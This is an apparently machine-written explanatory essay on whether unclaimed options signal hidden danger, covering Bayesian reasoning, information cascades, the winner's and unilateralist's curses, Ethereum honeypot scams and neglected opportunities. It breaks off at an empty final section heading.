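# Should an agent treat unusually uncontested options as evidence of hidden danger?

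## The question and the reasoning it needs

An uncontested option is one that looks valuable to an agent but that others have left alone, though they seemingly could have taken it. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program that chooses its own actions. It has to judge why the others left the option alone. They may have known of a danger that the agent has overlooked, but they may also have copied one another, wanted something else, or never looked.

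An old Chinese story illustrates the case for suspicion. Wang Rong (234–305), later a general and a minister, was seven when he and some other children found a roadside plum tree so full that its branches were breaking. The others ran to pick the fruit, but Wang Rong stayed where he was. When asked why, he said that a tree beside a road could have kept so many plums only if they were bitter. Somebody tried one and found that it was bitter. The story comes from Liu's *Shih-shuo Hsin-yü*, a fifth-century collection of tales about people who lived in China between about 150 and 420. The reporter Zhang Guangying retells it in *洛阳有绿李 名为嘉庆子* (2023), a newspaper article on the famous fruits of old Luoyang.

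In the same article, Zhang quotes a poem by Cao Zhi that suggests another explanation for the full tree, though Zhang doesn't point this out. The poem advises a gentleman not to bend down to his shoes in a melon field or straighten his hat under a plum tree, in case people take him for a thief. If the travellers on Wang Rong's road followed that advice, the tree would have been just as full even if its plums were sweet.

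A joke about economists uses similar reasoning. Two economists are walking down a street when one points out a $20 note on the ground. The other replies that there can't be one, because somebody would have picked it up already. People usually tell the joke to mock the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that the prices of shares, currencies and bonds already reflect everything there is to know about their value, so it is hard to make money by trading them. The economist John Kay thinks the sceptic is mostly right. People rarely drop banknotes, and others soon pick up the ones they drop, so something on the pavement that looks like a note is probably litter. But Kay also finds a contradiction in the reasoning. If everybody trusted it, nobody would bend down and real notes would stay on the ground, so the fact that others have left something alone is informative only while some people still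 check.

A post on the economics site Econlib takes a middle view, in which the pavement has real notes on it but also leaves and mud. Someone who thinks he sees a note is usually mistaken, but everyone else could easily have missed a real one. A reader of the post added the case of a bidder at an auction who thinks an item is a good buy at $2,000 and finds himself the highest bidder at $200. He may have missed a flaw, or the other bidders may have missed the item's value. Probability theory gives a general rule for judging which is more likely, although the reader thought no such rule would settle it. Applying the rule requires numbers that the bidder may not have.

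### What the agent needs to know

Scott Alexander, who found the joke unfair to economists, altered the scene in Slate Star Codex's *Money On The Ground*. In his version, the note has been lying in the middle of Times Square all week. It is unremarkable to be the first to notice a note that somebody has just dropped. But a note is so unlikely to last a week among Times Square crowds that the finder should begin to suspect a trick, such as a picture of a note painted on the pavement. The note looks the same in both scenes, but many more people have had the chance to take it in the second.

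A predecessor is an agent who may have faced the same option earlier. An abstention is any case in which a predecessor did not take the option, whatever the reason. Exposure is the extent to which predecessors noticed the option and were able to take it. Both conditions matter. One reader of Alexander's post asked how long a $20 note would last on the ground at a clinic for back injuries, where plenty of people might see it but few could bend down to pick it up.

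A hidden hazard is a possible harm that is missing from the agent's own model of the option. Another reader gave the example of a wallet that police have left as bait. The finder correctly sees a wallet with money in it but has no idea what will follow. An agent cannot describe such a harm in advance, but it can estimate the probability that one exists. If about one in ten of its earlier finds had something badly wrong with them, 10% is a reasonable starting estimate.

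In research on artificial agents, a policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation it may face. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the agent's task is to maximize the total. A harm that the reward function does not penalize is a hidden hazard even if the agent predicts it perfectly, because the agent can still count the outcome as a success. Predecessors' abstentions are part of their policies. To learn from an abstention, the agent has to infer what the predecessors knew or wanted from what they did.

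### Weighing an abstention

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A 10% chance of a hazard is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds of a hazard after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a hazard ÷ chance of the evidence if there is none)

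Statisticians call the quantity in brackets the likelihood ratio. Abstention is strong evidence of danger when it is much more likely with a hazard than without one, and no evidence when it is equally likely either way.

Suppose an option has a 10% prior chance of being hazardous, and none of five predecessors, who decided independently, took it. Each had a 0.5 probability of noticing it. A predecessor who noticed it would take it with probability 0.8 if it was safe and 0.1 if it was hazardous. This assumes that predecessors can usually, but not always, recognise the danger.

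If the option is safe, each predecessor takes it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and leaves it with probability 0.6, so all five leave it with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. If the option is hazardous, each predecessor takes it with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and leaves it with probability 0.95, so all five leave it with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. The likelihood ratio is 0.774 ÷ 0.078, or about 10. This raises the odds of a hazard from 1:9 to about 10:9, and the probability from 10% to a little over 52%.

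Now suppose each predecessor notices the option with probability 0.05 and everything else stays the same. All five leave a safe option untaken with probability 0.96⁵, about 0.815, and a hazardous one with probability 0.995⁵, about 0.975. The agent still observes that none of its five predecessors took the option, but the ratio is now only 1.2, and the chance of a hazard rises to about 12%.

| Chance that each predecessor noticed | All five abstain if safe | All five abstain if hazardous | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hazard afterwards |
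|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81.5% | 97.5% | 1.2 | 11.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 77.4% | 10 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 59.0% | 1,845 | 99.5% |

The bottom row is roughly Times Square after a week. With certain exposure, five independent abstentions leave almost no room for a safe option.

Often the agent will not know the exposure. Suppose it thinks 0.5 and 0.05 are equally likely. Averaged over the two, the chance of seeing five abstentions is about 0.45 for a safe option and 0.87 for a hazardous one, which puts the chance of a hazard at about 18%. This is much nearer to the 12% for an exposure of 0.05 than to the 52% for 0.5, because the abstentions are also evidence about exposure. If five people had all noticed a good option, at least one would probably have taken it, so the agent should raise its probability that exposure was low from 50% to about 85%.

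### When to take the option

A probability does not settle what to do until the agent sets the stakes beside it. If the agent takes the option, it collects the gain when the option is safe and suffers the loss when it is hazardous. If it leaves the option, it gets nothing either way. With *p* for the chance of a hazard, taking is worthwhile on average when (1 − *p*) × gain is larger than *p* × loss, which rearranges to:

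take the option only if *p* < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

The rule balances two mistakes. A false alarm is avoiding a safe option because others avoided it, and the agent misses the gain. A missed hazard is taking a dangerous option although the others' abstention was informative, and the agent suffers the loss. When the loss is five times the gain, the agent should avoid the option if the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. The agent in the first case, at 52%, should therefore avoid the option, and the agent in the second, at 12%, should take it. With five predecessors, the advice changes from taking the option to avoiding it when the chance that each of them noticed the option passes about 0.16. Two abstentions are enough to make the agent avoid the option if that chance is 0.5, but it takes seventeen if the chance is 0.05.

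A large enough loss can also make the predecessors' choices irrelevant. If the loss is ten times the gain, the threshold drops to about 9%, below the 10% chance the agent started with. The agent should then leave the option alone before learning what anyone else did, and abstentions can only confirm that choice.

So far the agent has had to take the option or leave it. Wang Rong's companions could also test the plums, since a child who bites into one bitter plum loses very little. If the loss is again five times the gain, a reliable check for the hazard would be worth up to about 0.47 of the gain to the agent who puts the risk at 52%, because that agent could then take the option when it proved safe. The check would be worth more to the agent at 12%, about 0.59 of the gain, because that agent would otherwise take the option unchecked and sometimes suffer the full loss.

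### When predecessors copy one another

The example multiplied five chances together, which is valid only because the five predecessors decided independently. Suppose instead that the first predecessor judged the option and the other four copied that decision. Five abstentions are then as likely as one. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 0.95 ÷ 0.6, about 1.6, and the chance of a hazard falls from 52% to 15%. That is below the 17% threshold, so the agent should now take the option rather than leave it.

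Copying of this kind can be rational. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models in which fully rational people follow their predecessors and ignore their own information. The second team called this an information cascade, a name still in use. A cascade is a run of choices in which each agent rationally follows earlier choices and ignores its private signal, which is evidence about the option that only that agent can see. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the three decades of theory that followed and restates the model in its simplest form.

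An option is equally likely to be good or bad. People decide one after another whether to adopt it, and each wants to adopt it if it is good and reject it if it is bad. Each has a private signal that is right more often than not, say 70% of the time. The signals are independent given the option's true state. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not their signals.

Ann goes first and has only her signal, so she follows it. Suppose she rejects. Bob, who goes second, can infer that her signal was bad. If his own is also bad, he rejects. If his is good, the two signals cancel and he is indifferent, so he tosses a coin. Suppose Bob rejects too.

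Carol chooses third. She knows that Ann had a bad signal and that Bob probably did too, although he may have had a good signal and rejected the option on a coin toss. Two rejections in a row have probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if the option is bad and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if it is good. The rejections are therefore evidence of about 3 to 1 against the option, while a good signal of her own is evidence of only 7 to 3 in its favour. Even with a good signal, she should put the chance that the option is good at 43%, so she rejects it whatever her signal was. Her choice therefore carries no information about her signal, which leaves the fourth person, and everyone after, in the same position as Carol.

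Two adoptions start a cascade of adoptions in the same way. If Ann and Bob choose differently, Carol infers that their signals were opposite, disregards both, and relies on her own signal, as Ann did. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that only the difference between the numbers of adoptions and rejections matters, and that a lead of two for either side starts a cascade.

How often does a cascade settle on the wrong choice? Suppose the option is in fact good. The first two people can do three things:

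- both adopt, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595;
- both reject, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195;
- choose differently, with probability 0.21, in which case the next pair starts afresh with the same chances.

A restart doesn't change the proportions, so if the option is good, the share of cascades that end in rejection is 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. If the option is bad, the same share end in acceptance, so about a quarter of cascades are wrong either way. A cascade is under way 79% of the time after two people and 96% of the time after four.

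A single person relying on a single signal would be wrong 30% of the time, and a crowd of any size does hardly better. If people could see one another's signals, the majority among five would be right 84% of the time, and a large crowd would almost always be right. If an indifferent Bob followed his own signal instead of the coin, the share of wrong cascades would fall to about 16%, since a second rejection would then always reflect a second bad signal.

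A long record of rejection can look like stronger evidence against an uncontested option than it is. After a hundred rejections in a row, the chance that the option is good is still 24.7%, the same as after two. If five people had each rejected it based on their own unfavorable signal, the chance would have fallen below 2%. Rejections also produce no outcomes that could reveal a mistake, whereas people who wrongly adopt something may visibly regret it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of kidney transplants in which patients refused good organs because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

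Cascades are fragile, however. If one more good signal became public after Ann and Bob had both rejected, the next person with a good signal would adopt, because two good signals together outweigh the two rejections. Similarly, an agent that knows something its predecessors could not have known has a reason to break with them. The model also assumes that rejections are as visible as adoptions, which some other models do not. Economists have since run experiments on how far real people behave like Carol.

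### Four positions and three questions of fact

There are four competing positions on what an agent should conclude, and each depends on which of these numbers it takes to be typical. Wang Rong's position is that abstention is a warning. Valuable things seldom go unclaimed where people pass, so the agent should presume that its predecessors saw the option and had a reason to leave it. The opposing view is that neglected options are opportunities. Most people do not search and many follow others, so an agent that backs away whenever it finds itself alone will miss many good options.

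A more conditional position is that the agent should ask who had the chance to take the option before drawing a conclusion, since exposure alone can change the answer from 12% to 52%. Those who favour caution about anything unfamiliar focus instead on the prior chance of a hazard and the size of the loss. They would have the agent hold back from what it does not understand even if it had no predecessors.

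The disagreement depends largely on three questions of fact. The first is whether observers interpret abstentions correctly. Under the arithmetic above, an agent should discount an abstention by a predecessor who probably never saw the option, and people or machines that cannot do this will benefit little from being told to weigh exposure. The second is whether the others judged for themselves. Five independent judgments look the same from outside as one judgment copied four times, but in the example they call for opposite choices. The third is whether abstention reveals danger or something else. If the predecessors mostly wanted other things, so that even those who noticed a safe option would have taken it with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, five abstentions at the higher level of exposure would raise the chance of a hazard from 10% to no more than 13%.

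## The case for reading abstention as a warning

### What is left after others have searched

Wang Rong's reasoning works best when taking a good thing uses it up. Travellers strip a tree of sweet plums, but they leave the rest of the fruit on a bitter tree after trying one. Even if they know nothing about plums beforehand, after a while most of the full trees beside the road will be bitter.

Scott Alexander turned his Times Square example into a general rule. Anyone who finds a way to make money that looks easy and risk-free, and that has been open for more than a very short time, should expect "something more sinister". A Slate Star Codex reader had once reasoned this way about a banknote that the people around him were leaving alone. He left it too, then saw a child pick it up and find excrement on it.

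The searchers can be inattentive if there are enough of them. Suppose 100 people a day walk past a real banknote, and each has only a 1% chance of noticing it and picking it up. The note has a 37% chance of lasting a day and less than a 0.1% chance of lasting a week. A picture of a note, which nobody can pick up, will still be there. If the object is still there after a week, an agent who at first thought a real note ten times as likely as a picture should now think a picture more than a hundred times as likely.

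This argument assumes that many searchers have had access to the option. Collectively, they must be able to recognise a gain and, at least after trying it, tell a real one from a false one. If the harm in a false gain appears only years later, people will take it as readily as a real one, and both kinds will disappear at the same rate. The searchers must also want roughly what the agent wants and be willing to do what getting it requires. A reader of Econlib imagined a pavement covered in real $20 notes that somebody has glued down. Everybody can see the notes, but they stay there because they are so hard to remove. The glue is a reason to doubt that the notes are as good as they look, even though it isn't a hidden hazard. Even financial markets meet these conditions imperfectly.

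Araujo, Wang and Wilson, in *The Times They Are a-Changing*, built a small version of this process in a laboratory. Three players each received one of four balls, and the fourth went into a pool. The balls had hidden values between 1 and 100, with an average of 50.5, and about half were worth exactly 1 or 100. At some point in the next three rounds, each player learned the value of their own ball and could keep it or swap it for the unseen ball in the pool. The pool starts with a random ball, but after a swap it holds one that a player has looked at and rejected. If players reject anything worth 50 or less, a rejected ball is worth about 13 on average.

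A player who learns his ball's value late should therefore be more willing to keep a poor one. About a third of the participants behaved this way. The rest used the same cut-off in every round, even after many repetitions, although their worst results tended to come from late swaps.

### The winner's curse

Winning an auction puts an agent in a similar position. Every other bidder chose not to offer more, so at the winning price the item is an uncontested option. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described what this means for companies that bid for drilling rights, a problem they called the winner's curse. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their employer had won everything it bid on at one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and wanted them to prevent a repeat.

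Suppose a tract of seabed is worth $100 million to any company that drills it, but no company knows this. Each company's geologists independently estimate its value at $70 million, $100 million or $130 million, with equal probability, so the estimates are right on average. Each company bids 10% less than its estimate to leave room for a profit, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid.

| Companies bidding | Highest estimate, on average | Price the winner pays | Winner's average result |
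|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.0 million | $90.0 million | gains $10.0 million |
| 2 | $113.3 million | $102.0 million | loses $2.0 million |
| 5 | $125.9 million | $113.3 million | loses $13.3 million |
| 10 | $129.5 million | $116.5 million | loses $16.5 million |

The company with the largest upward error in its estimate wins the tract, even though no company in the example is habitually optimistic. With more bidders, that error is likely to be larger. For the winner of a five-company auction to break even on average, all five would have to bid about 21% below their estimates. The engineers asked how a company should feel if it had won against 50 others instead of two or three, and answered "Ill." *On Competitive Bidding* later tested the engineers' claim in a formal model and found that it held much more generally.

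A company that reasons correctly can avoid the curse by lowering its bid, so we need evidence to know whether real bidders suffer from it. Thaler (1988) reviewed the early evidence in *The Winner's Curse*. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other objects, each jar worth $8. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

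The same two researchers set a problem in which the warning comes from the seller. A company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and will accept any offer at or above it, but the buyer must make an offer without knowing it. If he offers $60, he gets the company only when it is worth $60 or less to the owners. On average it is then worth $30 to them and $45 to him, so he loses $15 a share. Any positive offer loses money on average, yet more than nine in ten participants made one. When another team gave 69 students 20 attempts each, with feedback after every attempt, only five learned to offer $1 or less.

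The evidence from oil leases is harder to interpret. At the Alaska North Slope sale of 1969, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Walter Mead and two colleagues later calculated the returns on 1,223 leases that the US government issued in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969. They found that 62% were dry and another 16% were unprofitable. At a discount rate of 12.5%, the average lease lost $192,128 in present value.

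Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales using a discount rate of 5% after inflation, among other changes, and found instead that the companies would have made a profit even if oil prices had only kept pace with inflation. But they also found that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less, and that Texaco would have done best by bidding 15% of what it actually bid. So many companies probably bid too much, but it is less clear that they lost money as a result. According to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, economists have often hotly debated whether the curse exists.

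*Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, a study of US offshore leases, shows that fear of the winner's curse can keep companies from bidding at all. Some of those companies may have had favourable estimates of the tract, so an agent who counted each absence as a bad geological report would overstate the danger.

Language models make the error too. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had five models bid against copies of themselves for items whose value was uncertain but the same for every bidder. When the winner had to pay its own bid, four models' bids differed from the theoretical benchmark by 54% to 60%. People's bids differed by about 48%, a figure the researchers reconstructed from older experiments. GPT-5-mini, the only model that reasoned at length before bidding, came closest to the benchmark, with a difference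 of 30%. When each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, GPT-5-mini matched the benchmark almost exactly. The newest of the five models dates from August 2025.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that a selection similar to the one in auctions misleads people who, unlike bidders seeking a profit, want only what is best for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have brought rabbits to Australia but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

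In the model, each of *N* agents is able to carry out a project that will affect them all. The project has a true value, which may be negative, and each agent's estimate is this value plus an independent random error. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that a single agent mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

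1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, where nineteen decide against it and the twentieth does it anyway.

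An agent in this position can protect itself by recognizing that its decision matters only if nobody else will carry out the project. It should therefore estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else has considered it and declined. An agent that finds an uncontested option may be able to observe these abstentions, which agents in the model have to assume.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single agent should act whenever its estimate is above 0. With two agents, the threshold for each rises to 0.54, and with four, it rises to 1.

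Their general recommendation is the principle of conformity. When any one of several people could act alone for the common good, each should become less likely to act, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. They can pool their evidence, or each can lower their own estimate as in the calculation above. They can also keep their own opinions and leave the decision to a law, a vote or even an imagined vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

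The principle doesn't always favour inaction. When any member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides whether it goes ahead, so under the principle that member should be slower to block it.

The main objection comes from history, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied the opinion of their time. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses Bostrom and colleagues' admission to argue that the historical record does not support the principle.

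Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. This second reply is weak, because an agent that can choose the voters can usually get the result it wants. Their better reply is that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have partly corrected for it. Scientists today win prizes for originality, so the curse may now do more harm. But this means the principle improves decisions only where the bias towards acting alone is stronger than the pressures against it.

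In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for testing, because the later stages exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs may be right to expect failure, but society still gains when they try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, new technologies and areas without effective regulation. His example of ineffective regulation is leaded petrol, which went on sale in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to control pollution. He puts future artificial intelligence in all three groups.

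*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also works through a puzzle about what agents can learn from one another's silence. Suppose fifteen scientists could each publish a risky paper that is as likely to be good as harmful, and each scientist's judgment is right 75% of the time. One of them thinks the paper is good. If the other fourteen would have published had they agreed, their silence means they all judged it harmful, and he should keep quiet. But the others can reason in the same way, and would then keep quiet whatever they thought of the paper. In that case he learns nothing from their silence and may as well follow his own judgment. If they all do that, though, silence is again evidence of harm, and the reasoning starts over.

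The scientists can avoid this problem by each publishing only some of the time. If each scientist who thinks the paper is good publishes with a probability of about 15%, none of them can do better by changing strategy. The table below uses the same numbers to compare this rule with two others.

| Rule | A harmful paper comes out | A good paper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows his own judgment | 98.7% | almost never |
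| Each publishes 15% of the time if he thinks it good | 43% | 18% |
| All fifteen take a majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

A scientist who reasons carefully about the others' silence does much better than one who ignores it. He does even better if he can ask them what they think.

### Bait

So far nobody has meant the agent any harm. But some options stay open because their owner profits when somebody takes them.

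Ethereum is a public computer network that records payments in its own currency, ether. Anyone can add a program to it, called a smart contract, which holds ether and pays it out according to fixed rules. Everyone can see how much a contract holds, and many creators publish their contracts' source code. Nobody can correct a mistake in the code afterwards. Attackers who found such mistakes in 2016 and 2017 caused losses of more than $400 million in two cases alone. Many people therefore have the skill and the motive to look for flawed contracts. A contract that has an obvious flaw but still holds money resembles the banknote in Times Square.

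*The Art of The Scam* (Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) studies honeypots, which are Ethereum smart contracts designed as traps. The creator writes a contract with an apparent flaw and puts some ether in it as bait. To exploit the flaw, a visitor must first send ether. A second trick in the code keeps that ether in the contract, and the creator later withdraws it along with the bait.

In one type, the code seems to refund anyone who sends at least as much as the contract holds, and to pay them the contract's whole balance as well. A visitor who finds 1 ether there sends 1 ether and expects to receive 2. But Ethereum adds his payment to the balance before it runs the code, so the code compares his 1 ether with a balance of 2, and he gets nothing. He understood the flaw he was shown but didn't account for the order in which the network does things.

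Torres and colleagues searched about two million contracts created up to October 2018, and their software flagged 690 as honeypots. Many were copies of one another. Of the 323 distinct ones whose source code they could obtain, they confirmed by hand that 282 were honeypots. These had caught 240 victims and earned their creators $90,118, although only about 37% had caught anybody.

Most of the successful traps caught a single victim, and about 55% of first attempts came within a day of the contract's appearance. Torres and colleagues think that users look at earlier transactions before risking their money, which would mean they already treat other people's experience as a warning. Another explanation is that the creators usually removed the money within a day of catching someone, leaving nothing to tempt later visitors. The comments that users left on a public website are more direct evidence.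 Most of these comments were warnings. Of the 87 honeypots with comments, 20 caught a victim, but only four did so after the comment appeared.

*EF/CF* (2023) examined a collection that researchers use to test security software. It contained 31 contracts that seemed open to a well-known attack in which a caller withdraws money again before the contract has recorded the first withdrawal. Nineteen of them were honeypots, which are traps made to look like flawed contracts. The collection wasn't a random sample, and it may over-represent the most obvious flaws because honeypots are meant to be easy to find. Still, an agent who used it as a guide would put the chance of a trap at 61% before considering what anyone else had done, compared with 10% in the example of the five predecessors.

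However, bait doesn't have to look neglected. In *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) followed 83 Telegram channels whose organisers urged subscribers to buy a new digital token together and sell it when the price rose. In 2,629 of 3,677 such operations, the token's code let ordinary buyers purchase it but stopped them from getting their money out. Nearly all of these operations ran on BNB Smart Chain, a network similar to Ethereum. The organisers profited in 99.3% of the analysed cases and made more than $7 million in total.

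Before one of these operations, the token's creator made 30 small trades with himself to make the token look active. When the channel announced the token, 33 buyers spent about $1,589 and received no tokens. An agent who avoided only the options that others had left alone would have seen nothing wrong, because the useful warning was an absence of sellers. Across all the operations on BNB Smart Chain, including the genuine ones, 36% had five or fewer sellers, while only 8% had five or fewer buyers.

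Cernera and colleagues also built a tool that tests a token before the user risks any money. It copies the current state of the network, buys the token in the copy and tries to sell it, all within seconds. Selling immediately did not expose 191 of the tokens, because their code allowed sales at first and blocked them up to ten seconds later.

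## The case for treating neglected options as opportunities

### Why some gains must remain

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that somebody has to keep checking prices, just as Kay said of the pavement.

In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They can pay for research that reveals part of the risky asset's return in advance, but the rest is random. Traders who have paid buy more when the news is good, which raises the price, so the others can learn something from the price without paying. They can't learn everything, because the price also depends on the asset's supply, which they don't observe.

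A price can't reflect everything traders could learn from research, because research costs money. If it did, any trader could stop paying for research and do just as well, so all of them would stop, and the price would reflect none of it. But if nobody did research, a trader who did would have an advantage over the others. The market can only settle in between, at what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where the price is wrong by just enough to cover the cost of research.

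Their equations also give the size of the gap. As long as some traders do research and others don't:

share of the learnable variation that the price hides = (e^(2*ac*) − 1) ÷ *n*

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, *c* is the cost of research, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part of the return divided by the variance of the part due to chance. If the two variances are equal and *a* × *c* is 0.05, the price fails to reflect about 10.5% of the variation that research would explain. If research costs a tenth as much, that share falls to about 1%. Glancing at a pavement takes almost no effort, so real banknotes should be rare there, but an option that takes months of study to recognise may remain available much longer.

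In the theorem's equilibrium, traders who do research are no better off, after paying for it, than those who don't. To do better, an agent has to search more efficiently than others, want something they don't, or be able to do something they can't.

### Gains that others have no reason to collect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, asked in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) when we should expect other people to have missed something valuable. He argued that where many capable people want the same thing, such as money or fame, and can keep what they find, the easy gains will be gone. He calls such a system inexploitable. But an inexploitable system can still make obvious mistakes, and it can be inadequate, meaning that it leaves cheap ways of producing some good, such as health, untried.

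In a booming town, for example, optimists may push house prices far above what the houses will later be worth. An investor who sees this can't bet against an individual house, so the prices stay too high. But he and many others could buy any house that was too cheap. A buyer there should expect many overpriced houses and still be suspicious of a bargain.

Sometimes a gain is real and visible but not worth collecting. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the betting site PredictIt put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60%, while its larger rival BetFair put it at 80%. In principle, a bettor could have spent 80 cents across the two sites and collected a dollar whoever won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and it limited each bet to $850. Yudkowsky expected to make little more than $30 after tax from buying Clinton shares there, so he didn't bother.

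Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. The people who make a decision may not be those who benefit from it. Some people may know things that others need to know but can't verify. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad arrangement that nobody can improve alone. Suppose researchers want citations and funders want prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither will stay undone, because an altruistic researcher couldn't find a funder, and an altruistic funder couldn't find a qualified researcher.

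Yudkowsky acted on this reasoning when his wife's winter depression did not respond to the standard treatment, sitting in front of a bright lamp. He searched for anyone who had tried much more light and found nothing. Since few researchers had much to gain from trying it, he didn't take their silence as evidence that it wouldn't work. Trying it himself risked little more than the price of some LED bulbs. He hung about 130 of them around their home, and her depression mostly went away. One recovery is weak evidence for a treatment, and somebody else had already tried the idea and written about it, so it was less neglected than it seemed.

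The main weakness of this approach is that anyone can invent a story about why a system is broken, as Yudkowsky admits. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, describes people who rushed into problems without checking whether others were already competing hard to solve them, and then failed. An agent should therefore check whether many competent people are pursuing the same goal. If they are, it should presume that they have already examined the neglected option.

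Even where the account is right, it only explains why people might leave a good option alone. This moves the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule towards 1. At a ratio of 1, an agent that initially put the chance of a hidden hazard at 10% would still put it at 10%.

### Abilities that others lack

The LessWrong forum contributor johnswentworth accepts that big, easy windfalls rarely last. But he argues that someone who is the best in the world at a relevant skill can take options that others can't, and that it is easier to be the best at a combination of skills than at any one of them. In his example, becoming a top expert in proteomics (the study of the proteins in living things) or in macroeconomic modelling is harder than becoming good enough at both that nobody is better at the two together.

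Suppose one person in 1,000 has each of two unrelated skills, so one in a million has both. If 10,000 people have looked at an option that requires only one of the skills, about ten of them could have taken it, and the fact that they didn't is evidence about the option. If it requires both skills, there is a 99% chance that none of them could have taken it, so the fact that nobody did is weak evidence of danger.

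However, a rare combination of abilities is useful only if the agent is right that the option requires it. An agent that overrates its abilities will ignore people who understood the option and rejected it.

The blog post *If it were easy …* criticizes the saying "If it were easy, someone would have done it." The saying is much less convincing if we change "easy" to "easy for you". It would also have misled the first person to do any easy thing, and it doesn't account for recent changes that made something easy.

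*The Inefficient Market Hypothesis*, a forum post, takes the opposite view to the economist in the joke. It advises a genius to expect hundred-dollar bills "all over the place". The writer had once offered to put readers in touch with a Chinese exporter of N95 masks. Only two replied, and one of them didn't bother to install the necessary messaging app. This shows that people ignore offers, although most of the readers may not have wanted masks.

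One reader replied that the agent is competing with the smartest person who isn't too busy with other opportunities, not with the average person. Another described an online game in which dangerous areas paid more, but most players thought the reward wasn't worth the risk. Established players attacked newcomers there to keep them out. Players who had stayed a while could earn the extra money with little risk, so the common view was correct only for newcomers.

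### Neglected causes

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. Its members often compare causes by multiplying three quantities:

good done per extra dollar = good done per 1% of the problem solved × percentage of the problem solved per 1% more resources × percentage increase in resources per extra dollar

Some frameworks compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. An extra $10,000 raises the budget of a $1 million field by 1%, but that of a $10 million field by only 0.1%. If the two causes are equally important and tractable, the money does ten times as much good in the smaller field. In that case, neglect is itself a reason to expect a high return.

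Neglected causes can offer a better average return than crowded ones even if many are neglected because they are intractable, which is the usual objection to choosing them. Suppose there are 100 equally important problems and money can help solve half of them. Funders examine 80 at random and support the 40 where money helps. Of the 60 problems left, money can help solve only ten, all among the 20 that funders never examined. A donor who picks one of the 60 at random has a one in six chance of doing any good. But if money does ten times as much good in those ten problems as in the funded ones, the donor's average return is still about 1.7 times the return from giving to a funded problem.

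If the funders had examined 98 problems, only one of the 51 neglected ones would be solvable, and the average return on them would drop to a fifth of the return in a crowded field. Neglect can still make a cause more attractive even when it suggests the cause is less tractable. The calculation also assumes that a donor can do nothing worse than waste the money. The average return would be lower if outsiders could aggravate some of the neglected problems.

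### What happened to gains in the stock market

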